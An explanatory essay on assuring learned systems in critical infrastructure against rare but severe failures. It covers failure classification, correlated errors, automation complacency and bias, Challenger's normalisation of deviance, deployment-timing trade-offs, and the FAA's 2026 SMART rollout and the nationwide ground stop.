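# Assuring learned systems in critical infrastructure against rare but severe failures

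## What counts as a rare but severe failure of a learned system?

A learned system takes part of its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by engineers. The engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model, usually a neural network, until its outputs fit the examples well. Such systems now drive cars with nobody at the wheel and advise air traffic managers. Assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to rely on. This is hardest for failures so rare that years of ordinary use may pass without one, and so severe that a single one can kill people or stop a national service.

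Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, where words such as "hazard" and "risk" have narrower meanings than in everyday speech. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that writers on AI use these words without their precise meanings, and so can mistake a system that merely does what its makers intended for a safe one.

### The basic terms

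A traffic-light controller at a junction might use a neural network to count the waiting cars, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images, and ordinary code to turn the counts into green times. The network is a *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the component slightly more broadly to include the hardware that runs the model and the processing just before and after it.

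A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Green lights for two crossing streams of traffic are a hazard even if the road is empty. A hazard is also different from a failure to perform the task. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that has to move into the correct lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross the lane line if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could make every turn on its route and still break that requirement.

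*Severity* is how bad the worst credible outcome of a hazard would be. A traffic light stuck on red delays some drivers on a side road by a few minutes, while green lights shown to crossing traffic can kill people. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or decision, such as wrong light settings per million decisions. In civil aviation, the tolerable failure rate depends on severity. Pai cites American guidance that allows a "minor" failure, which slightly raises the crew's workload or causes passengers some discomfort, about once in 1,000 flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the US regulator's target for catastrophic failures as one in a billion flight hours, a millionth of the rate allowed for minor ones.

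The *operating domain* is the conditions, such as roads, weather and traffic, in which the makers intend a system to work. For the junction, it might include rain and street lighting but not snow on the camera. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several units or safeguards together from a single cause. If a supplier sends the same faulty update to every junction in a city, having many junctions offers no protection against the fault.

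### Random and systematic faults

Safety engineers classify failures by how they arise. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the standard IEC 61508, which defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs "at a random time" and results from degradation of the hardware. Examples are a signal lamp burning out or a relay sticking. Nobody can predict which lamp will fail next, but engineers can calculate a dependable failure rate from records of many lamps. A spare also helps a great deal, because two working lamps seldom burn out in the same hour.

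A systematic failure has a fixed cause and recurs whenever that cause does. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate it. Repair without such a change usually leaves the cause in place, and engineers can trigger the failure by simulating its cause. Both points come from the standard's notes, which PBL reproduces in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. Software failures are systematic because code does not wear out.

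Britain had a costly example on 28 August 2023, when the software that prepares flight plans for air traffic controllers stopped. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the country's Civil Aviation Authority, traces the stop to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two waypoints with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, which is just beyond British airspace. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, it matched the wrong DVL and placed the exit before the entry. It was designed to shut down rather than pass doubtful data to controllers, so it shut down. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

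NATS (2023), the company that runs the service, reported a week later that the backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feeds. Those precautions protect against a power cut or a broken disk, but not against a fault in the logic, which both machines shared. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without losing both machines at once. While it was down, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people. The panel found no reported safety occurrence that resulted directly from the failure, so it was a severe failure of service, not safety. The system was also conventional software, with rules that people had written and could read.

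Learned components fail in much the same way, and Pai explains why. A trained network that has stopped learning is a fixed function: the same image always produces the same answer, and if the answer is wrong today it will be wrong tomorrow. Chance enters only through what the world puts in front of the camera. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

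P(failure) = Σ e(*x*) · p(*x*)

Here e(*x*) is 1 if the network answers input *x* wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and p(*x*) is how often that input occurs. A network's failure rate therefore depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose the network at the junction misses cyclists against a low sun. Such images might be one in ten million over the whole year, but one in a thousand on clear December afternoons at a west-facing junction. The failure rate on those afternoons is then ten thousand times higher, although the network is unchanged. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe a slower version of this, in which a model "ages" because its input data drift away from its training data.

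Some errors do not fit this pattern because they arise by chance. The chip that runs a network can fail at random, and some systems choose part of their output at random. AI agents built on language models, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, may succeed at a task and then fail at it under identical conditions, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. But a typical camera network does not choose its output at random.

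Specialists disagree about whether it makes sense to give such a component a failure probability. Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure the safety of software as if its failures were random, and thinks the attempt distracts from the design flaws that cause them. Aviation guidelines follow similar reasoning. They prescribe how rigorously developers must work on software but set no failure probability for it. Pai does assign a probability, but the disagreement is smaller than it appears because this probability describes how often the surroundings supply an input that the network gets wrong. It is valid only while the mix of inputs stays stable, and Pai uses it to set a target, not to show that a component meets it.

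### What average accuracy hides

If a region has 1,000 learned signal controllers and each makes a decision every 10 seconds, together they make 8.64 million decisions a day. If 99.9999% of those decisions are correct, about 9 a day are wrong. Most of these errors do no harm, such as a green phase that runs a few seconds too long or a bus that has to wait. If one error in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous error occurs about once every three years.

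The 99.9999% accuracy figure does not show what fraction of errors are dangerous. If one error in 100 were dangerous, accuracy would still be 99.9999%, and a dangerous error would occur every 12 days. In either case, a trial of a million decisions would produce about one error, which would probably be harmless.

Rabanser and colleagues object to the way developers test AI agents for the same reason. An average success rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted database equally, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on known tasks from one that could fail on any task. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breaches. They exclude this score from their overall measure of reliability because averaging would hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm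 in the remaining 1%. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. Office tasks differ from controlling traffic lights, but the result shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee improvement in a system's other qualities.

The three-year figure rests on three generous assumptions: every decision has the same chance of being wrong, at every junction and hour; the dangerous share of errors stays fixed; and errors are independent. Systematic faults violate all three. The camera records nearly the same scene ten seconds after a wrong decision, so an error caused by low sun may repeat thirty times in five minutes. Other junctions that face the same way and run the same network may go wrong at the same time.

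The table compares three regions with the same accuracy and the same 9 errors a day. In the third region, dangerous errors occur at 100 junctions at the same time.

| Dangerous errors | Average interval | Chance of ten years without any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 errors, independent | 3.2 years | 4% |
| 1 in 100 errors, independent | 12 days | practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 errors, in bursts of 100 | 317 years between bursts | 97% |

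Clustering doesn't change the long-run average number of failures, but it changes what the people who run the traffic lights experience. Ten years without a failure would be surprising if errors were independent, but is almost certain if they come in bursts. When a burst does come, a hundred junctions show green to crossing traffic on one afternoon, which is far worse for the ambulance service than a hundred such events spread over three centuries.

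Pai's worked example illustrates the size of the effect. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. The network may miss the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of seven or more among twelve would be about 1 in 20,000, well within the target of 1 in 5,000 per taxi operation. But the images are taken moments apart and show the same sign in the same light, and Pai concedes that they are not independent. If all twelve succeeded or failed together, the system would miss one sign in ten, 2,000 times as often as if the misses were independent. The actual failure rate lies somewhere between the two, so Pai requires tests on image sequences that preserve the correlation between images.

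### Three roles for the machine

How much harm an error can do depends on what the machine is allowed to do with its output. When it *advises*, a person takes the action. In Pai's analysis, the sign detector's failure counts as minor partly because the detector only warns the pilots, who are watching for signs anyway. When the machine *acts under supervision*, it does the work while a person watches and steps in if necessary. When it *acts alone*, nobody is ready to catch a mistake in time.

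For road vehicles, these roles correspond roughly to the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering society. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) places Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2, where drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must stay alert and ready to take control. At Level 3, which Mercedes has offered in California and Nevada, the car drives itself only in certain circumstances. Levels 4 and 5 are for fully autonomous vehicles. A traffic signal controller could fill any of the three roles. It could propose a timing plan to an operator, set the lights while the operator watches, or set them overnight with nobody in the control room.

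A person in the loop makes harm less likely because both the person and the machine must fail. If pilots overlooked one sign in 1,000 and the alert failed for one in 5,000, both would miss the same sign once in five million. That multiplication again assumes the failures are independent. Fog can be a common cause of both failures because it hides a sign from the pilot and the camera. People also watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while, which researchers call automation complacency. If the supervisor has stopped watching, a failure of the machine alone is in effect enough to cause harm.

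### How rare fatal crashes are among human drivers

The natural first comparison for a self-driving car is with human drivers. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, records 36,297 fatal crashes in 3,294 billion miles of driving. That is 1.10 per 100 million miles, or one in about 91 million miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, 91 million miles is about three million hours of driving. Police reported some 6.18 million crashes of all kinds that year, around 170 for each fatal one.

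Deaths slightly outnumber fatal crashes, at 39,254, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, and the rate is falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 and 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. State estimates for that quarter range from 0.38 in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi. The national rate also includes drunk drivers, motorcycles and lorries on all types of road, and crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of deaths in 2024. A fair human benchmark would be the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, which may therefore differ a good deal from the national rate.

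*Humans are very reliable agents*, a forum post, converts the road death rate into a rate per decision. At 100 decisions per mile and one death per 100 million miles, drivers make a fatal mistake about once in ten billion decisions, which is 10,000 times rarer than the errors of the signal controllers above. Readers rightly objected that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with the next one, and that road and vehicle engineers deserve part of the credit. Because the low death rate owes much to drivers' chances to recover from their many errors, a per-decision death rate for people does not measure the same thing as a network's error rate. Rates per mile or per hour are better for this comparison because they count the harm that remains after any correction.

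## Why are usually reliable systems trusted too early?

People trust a system too early when they rely on it more than the evidence about its failures justifies. This can happen even when the machine is good and the people are careful. In the region with 1,000 learned signal controllers, a dangerous error occurs about once every three years. If five teams share the control room around the clock, each team will be on duty for one about every 16 years. Until then, every time they check the screens, the lights are fine and the check makes no difference. Operators turn their attention to roadworks and broken lamps, where their work visibly matters. They seldom set the lights by hand, so they get worse at it. Their managers see years without an accident and conclude that the system is safe. The managers let it run more junctions, then run overnight with nobody watching, and they cut the staff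 whose checks never found anything.

The network's failure rate has not changed, but a failure is now more likely to hurt someone because fewer people are watching and they are out of practice. The managers have also misread the accident-free years as evidence of how safely the network would run alone. Its supervisors helped produce that record, and whenever they caught an error, the network looked more reliable than it was.

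### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, that automation leaves people with a hard job. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to do without them, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators keep the rest, which mostly means watching the automatic system and taking over when it cannot handle a situation.

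Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, but after years of only watching may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. They need an up-to-date picture of the process as well. People who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, and nobody can do that in the few seconds that some emergencies allow.

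Watching an automated system is no easier. In experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Judging a trained network is harder still, because there are no written rules to compare its decisions with.

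Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A manager who has to cut a budget is likely to think they need the least. She also noted a concern that later generations of operators would lack the skills of the former manual operators who monitored the automated plants of her day. If so, the first years after automation may be safer than later years, yet people base their trust on those first years.

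In her paper, she argues from earlier studies and industrial practice. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided what they describe as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simulated flight. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one.

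High reliability alone does not explain the result, because the constant routine's reliability was consistently low in some cases. The lack of change seems to have mattered too. When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Each session lasted only half an hour, so this finding is consistent with the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites. Control-room designers are left with an awkward choice, because supervisors with other duties may neglect the monitoring, while supervisors without other duties cannot stay attentive for a whole shift. Bainbridge had already rejected the idea of keeping people alert by deliberately making the computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it.

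People also follow a machine's wrong instructions. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of mistake as *automation bias*. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not report it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

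| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 routine events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid got about 11 more routine events right but about 6 fewer of the other twelve, so anyone who looked only at the overall score would recommend the aid. If a mistake on one of those twelve is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on a routine event, the aid does more harm than good. Traffic-light errors differ in harm by far more than that.

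The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% on average when it was really 94%. Telling operators that a system is fallible is therefore weak protection.

Advice from AI had a similar effect in a more realistic task. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) summarise their *npj Digital Medicine* study, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how concerned they were about patients in ten historical intensive-care cases. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to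 120% worse and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, even in cases that were easy for nurses without AI.

The notes pointed to the underlying data and might have helped people spot a bad prediction, but they had very little influence, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants relied on the prediction, which the screen displayed as a solid red bar. Morey and colleagues think the AI changed how people assessed the patients, and do not attribute the result to a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. The algorithm's mistakes caused the nurses' mistakes, so the two were not independent checks, even though they had different weaknesses.

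All three experiments were simulations, and almost all the participants in the last two were students. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed at 12 events in little more than an hour of flying, whereas a team of signal operators may wait 16 years for a dangerous error. Longer quiet periods probably make people less attentive, but an experiment an hour or two long cannot measure by how much. However, operators of real infrastructure have long training, colleagues, procedures and responsibility for the outcome. Morey and colleagues say that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes, but their study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to settle the question for professionals. The experiments give good reason to expect both kinds of error in a control room, but little basis for estimating how often they would occur. Lapses of attention do happen outside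 the laboratory. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been looking at a phone.

### What managers conclude from a quiet record

Managers decide how far to rely on the system, and they also see a record with few failures. The American space shuttle is a well-documented case. In January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the investigating commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected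 to lose only one.

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record gave little basis for choosing between the two estimates. But Feynman pointed out that a system as safe as the managers believed would have produced only perfect flights, while a riskier one would also produce troubles and near failures, and the shuttle had produced many of these.

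On space shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas eroded O-rings or leaked past them, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. That bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not mean the beam to crack. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could know it would stop at a third the next time.

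The rules for the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines weakened more gradually. NASA seems to have started from a practice of the US aviation regulator, which required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the planned service time. Because engineers kept replacing parts, NASA began applying the rule to components instead of whole engines. After cracks appeared in blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. Some later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Officials then argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

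The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this process the *normalisation of deviance* in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When a part first behaves unexpectedly, people treat the behaviour as a warning, study it, then find grounds to accept it and fly again. If nothing goes wrong, they come to see the deviation as normal and judge the next, slightly larger one against it. In Vaughan's account, each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, so nobody had to break a rule or knowingly risk lives.

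A near miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers find it hard to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. The calculated risk, however, may be as high as ever. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) showed that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful.

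Suppose a city's traffic-signal controllers give crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time ten times a year, and one in a hundred of these failures leads to a crash. The city can then expect an average of one crash every ten years, with a 61% chance of no crashes in any five-year period. A manager who counts only crashes will therefore probably see no sign of a problem after five years, although counting the signal failures would have given about 50 warnings.

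BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports evidence from outside the laboratory, drawn from in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised near misses, instead of treating them as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the project. The tendency to treat near misses as successes is therefore not inevitable, but the records cannot show that the leaders' emphasis was what prevented it, because leaders may stress safety most on projects where engineers already look hardest for trouble.

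### Pressure to deploy

Commercial and political interests add to the trust created by a record without severe failures. Every AI tool that Morey and colleagues tested had performed impressively on its own, which put organisations under considerable pressure to deploy it. Testing people and AI together revealed significant weaknesses every time, but such tests are slower and more expensive. In a 2020 essay on the blog Caches to Caches, a robotics researcher also points to the profits available to the first company to offer a service, and to publicity that leads buyers to overestimate AI. The researcher warns of a "valley of AI trust", a dip in overall safety when people adopt automation too early.

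The essay also cites a prediction that society would accept self-driving cars only if they caused one death per billion hours, compared with one per million for human drivers. It treats the popularity of Tesla's Autopilot as proof that people did not require this. Autopilot still needs a supervising driver, so its popularity is weak evidence about driverless cars, but it does suggest that buyers will use a system long before anyone has shown it to be a thousand times safer than they are.

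Governments have competing aims too. In 2017 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to make exemptions easier to grant, so that more self-driving cars could reach the road sooner. Many cities were competing to host tests, hoping for a share of a market that forecasters put at $42 billion by 2025, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article from the American policy research organisation RAND.

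*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) uses the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation does not perform. Such decisions are tempting because removing a supervisor saves money within the year, while the added risk may not show for a decade.

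### The cost of waiting

Distrust can also lead to deaths each year that it delays a machine safer than the person it replaces. Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect of useful automation "disuse" and treat it as a problem in its own right. False alarms are a common cause, and they are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. If a dangerous state arises once in 100,000 hours and an alarm sounds falsely once in 1,000 hours, operators will hear about 100 false alarms for every real one and may well start to ignore the alarm.

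Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND put numbers on the cost of delay in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled 500 possible futures for road traffic in the United States. In most of them, introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the short term, and in all of them it saved more in the long term. RAND's article illustrates this with two scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
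|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, self-driving cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. The dates have slipped, but the comparison does not depend on the exact years.

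The gain in the first years is small. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars drove 5% of all miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. Most of the 1.1 million lives are saved later, when the cars are common and much safer. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster by driving many miles on public roads. If developers could make them nearly perfect by 2035 with small test fleets and simulation, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths than it does in the late scenario. Early introduction would still have an advantage, because buyers take decades to replace their old cars.

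The model also represents safety as an average relative to human drivers, which leaves out the danger of many cars failing at once. Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car. It states that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

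The argument for early deployment is strongest where many people die under the present system, as on the roads. It is much weaker for air traffic control, where fatal accidents are already so rare that a delay would lead to few deaths, while a badly handled introduction could cause many. Early deployment also does not require removing supervisors early. A city can let a network propose signal timings for years and record every hazard. It can keep its operators in practice by having them set the lights themselves for part of each shift, as Bainbridge suggested for industrial plants.

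Even a threshold as modest as "10% safer than the average driver" is useful only if someone can tell when a car has reached it. Kalra and Groves pointed out in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell before the cars were in wide use.

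## How are learned systems entering traffic control and other infrastructure?

Outside road vehicles, learned systems have tended to enter infrastructure as advisory tools. They predict traffic, demand or faults, and a person decides how to respond. An agency can introduce such a tool quickly because the people who did the work before are still there and responsible for it. The agency may also feel less need to publish evidence first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, moved fast and published little when it introduced a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) in the autumn of 2026.

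### What SMART does

On 22 June 2026 the FAA awarded the software company Air Space Intelligence a contract for two linked systems. The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes the larger one as the new backbone of the command centre that balances air traffic against capacity across the country. SMART, an enhancement within that system, coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The whole effort costs $875 million, according to *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). Previously, staff often had to collect weather, airport capacity and other data from many screens and spreadsheets.

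The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a system that analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict traffic flows. The system, which combines about 200 data streams, then recommends routes and departure times and updates both as conditions change during the day.

Suppose forecasters expect storms west of Washington at 4 p.m., and airlines have scheduled 60 flights that hour through a block of airspace that can take only 45 in such weather. Without a good forecast, controllers might discover the excess only once the aircraft are taxiing or in the air. A planning tool could find it in the morning and propose that ten flights leave later and five take another route. The "conflicts" that the FAA says SMART identifies appear to be schedule clashes of this kind, not aircraft on course to collide.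 Controllers keep aircraft apart, with on-board systems such as ACAS X as a last resort.

Officials at the command centre in Virginia send SMART's recommendations to control towers and other facilities, where controllers can follow or ignore them, as Klawans (2026) explains in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*. SMART's role is therefore advisory, at least formally.

The FAA began limited use of the SMART tool on 21 September at the three main airports around Washington, with an initial 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, after 50 days, it extended SMART to all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft cruising between airports. By then the tool had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to an FAA statement cited in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

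The 180 reroutes saved a total of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons of fuel, a modest but real benefit if the figures hold. They provide almost no evidence about rare failures. Fewer than four flights a day took a new route, and if one reroute in 10,000 were dangerous, the chance of finding one among 180 would be less than 2%. The count also leaves out the recommendations that staff rejected, which would be more useful to a safety assessor than the accepted ones.

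Neither the announcement nor the fact sheet contains test results. The head of Air Space Intelligence called the technology "commercially proven", since major airlines already use it. Their use is evidence that the software runs reliably and that its advice can save fuel. But each airline plans only its own flights, while the FAA manages the flights of all airlines at once. A mistake in the FAA's forecast of total traffic could send too many aircraft to the same place, and no single airline's record would reveal that risk.

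### The dispute over evidence

On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, called for the government to suspend it. A conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of his worries, but on 9 October he joined more than two dozen House Democrats in asking for a pause. According to *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026), they had heard that frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. They also asked how the tool would perform during severe weather and equipment outages, and who would be accountable if one of its recommendations contributed to an accident.

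Four days later, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate how the FAA had managed SMART's safety risks and what measurable standards the agency was using to judge the tool's performance. They also worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Hallucination is mainly a fault of language models, and the FAA does not specify in its public description what kind of model SMART uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether this worry is well founded.

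*Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA answered the general concern by saying that its staff decide whether to act on a recommendation and that SMART neither controls aircraft nor replaces controllers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace. The fact sheet describes SMART as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems, with controllers still responsible for separation.

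This describes who has authority, but not how often the recommendations are wrong or how often staff notice. The students in Skitka's experiment also had full authority over their aid, but followed most of its wrong instructions. SMART's users are professionals with more time to think, so their error rate may be far lower. The FAA could check the recommendations by running the tool on past days of bad weather and comparing its plans with what happened. It could then give staff some deliberately faulty plans and count how many they reject.

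On 24 November, two weeks after the national expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote again to say they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated the system beforehand. They asked which data the agency had used for validation and what would keep traffic moving if the software went down. They also raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment.

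They asked for a reply by 30 November, but the FAA does not appear to have published one as of early December. At a House hearing on 1 December, Representative Hank Johnson pressed Bedford on testing SMART. *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (Mitchell, 2026), an account of the hearing, includes no answer from him.

The members of Congress who signed these letters are all Democrats, but Wilkinson notes that aviation workers and the airline industry have reportedly raised concerns too. None of this shows that SMART is defective, and the FAA may well have good unreleased test results. But people outside the agency can't check them, and the FAA expanded the tool's use before the planned 90 days were over.

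### The ground stop of 13 November

On 13 November, three days after SMART went national, the FAA stopped departures across the United States. Communications had become unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The ground stop lasted from around 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m., and more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautions that the stop did not directly cause all of the cancellations.

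Within an hour, people on cable news and social media speculated that SMART had caused the outage. America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a newsletter's running log of the evidence, noted that evening that the only evidence against SMART was the timing. Duffy rejected the idea the same night because SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers the aircraft near airports and en route. The FAA later ruled it out too, on the grounds that SMART feeds nothing directly into the air traffic control system.

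Duffy and the FAA's denial on the first evening deserves some caution because they had an obvious interest in clearing their new tool and nobody yet knew the cause. Much better evidence came later. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that investigators traced the trouble to a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds were overwhelming old equipment. The network stabilised when its contractor, L3Harris, blocked both sites.

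An L3Harris technician was installing a new router at El Dorado just before the outage. The first attempt failed, and on the second he "forced it through", in Mitchell's words. SMART's expansion also came just before the outage, but investigators could trace a path to the overload only from the router, and blocking that path ended the overload.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a change caused an outage, because large organisations are always changing something. If the FAA and its contractors made one notable change a week, an outage on a random day would have about a 43% chance of falling within three days after a change. An outage soon after a change is a good reason to investigate the system, but investigators have to find a mechanism to show that the change caused it.

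Even with a mechanism in hand, the parties disagreed about what had gone wrong, and the official explanation shifted within days:

| Date (2026) | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Duffy | Problems in older analogue equipment |
| 14 November | Duffy | Contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment |
| Later in November | The router's maker | The router worked as its installer had configured it |
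| 30 November | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and moving a circuit from copper to fibre made it worse |
| 1 December | Bedford | A forced installation and possibly flawed equipment set off a flood of messages on old copper lines |

These accounts are largely compatible, since new equipment may have produced the flood and old lines may have been unable to handle it. At the end of the month, the FAA's own account, dated 15 November, still described the root cause as under investigation.

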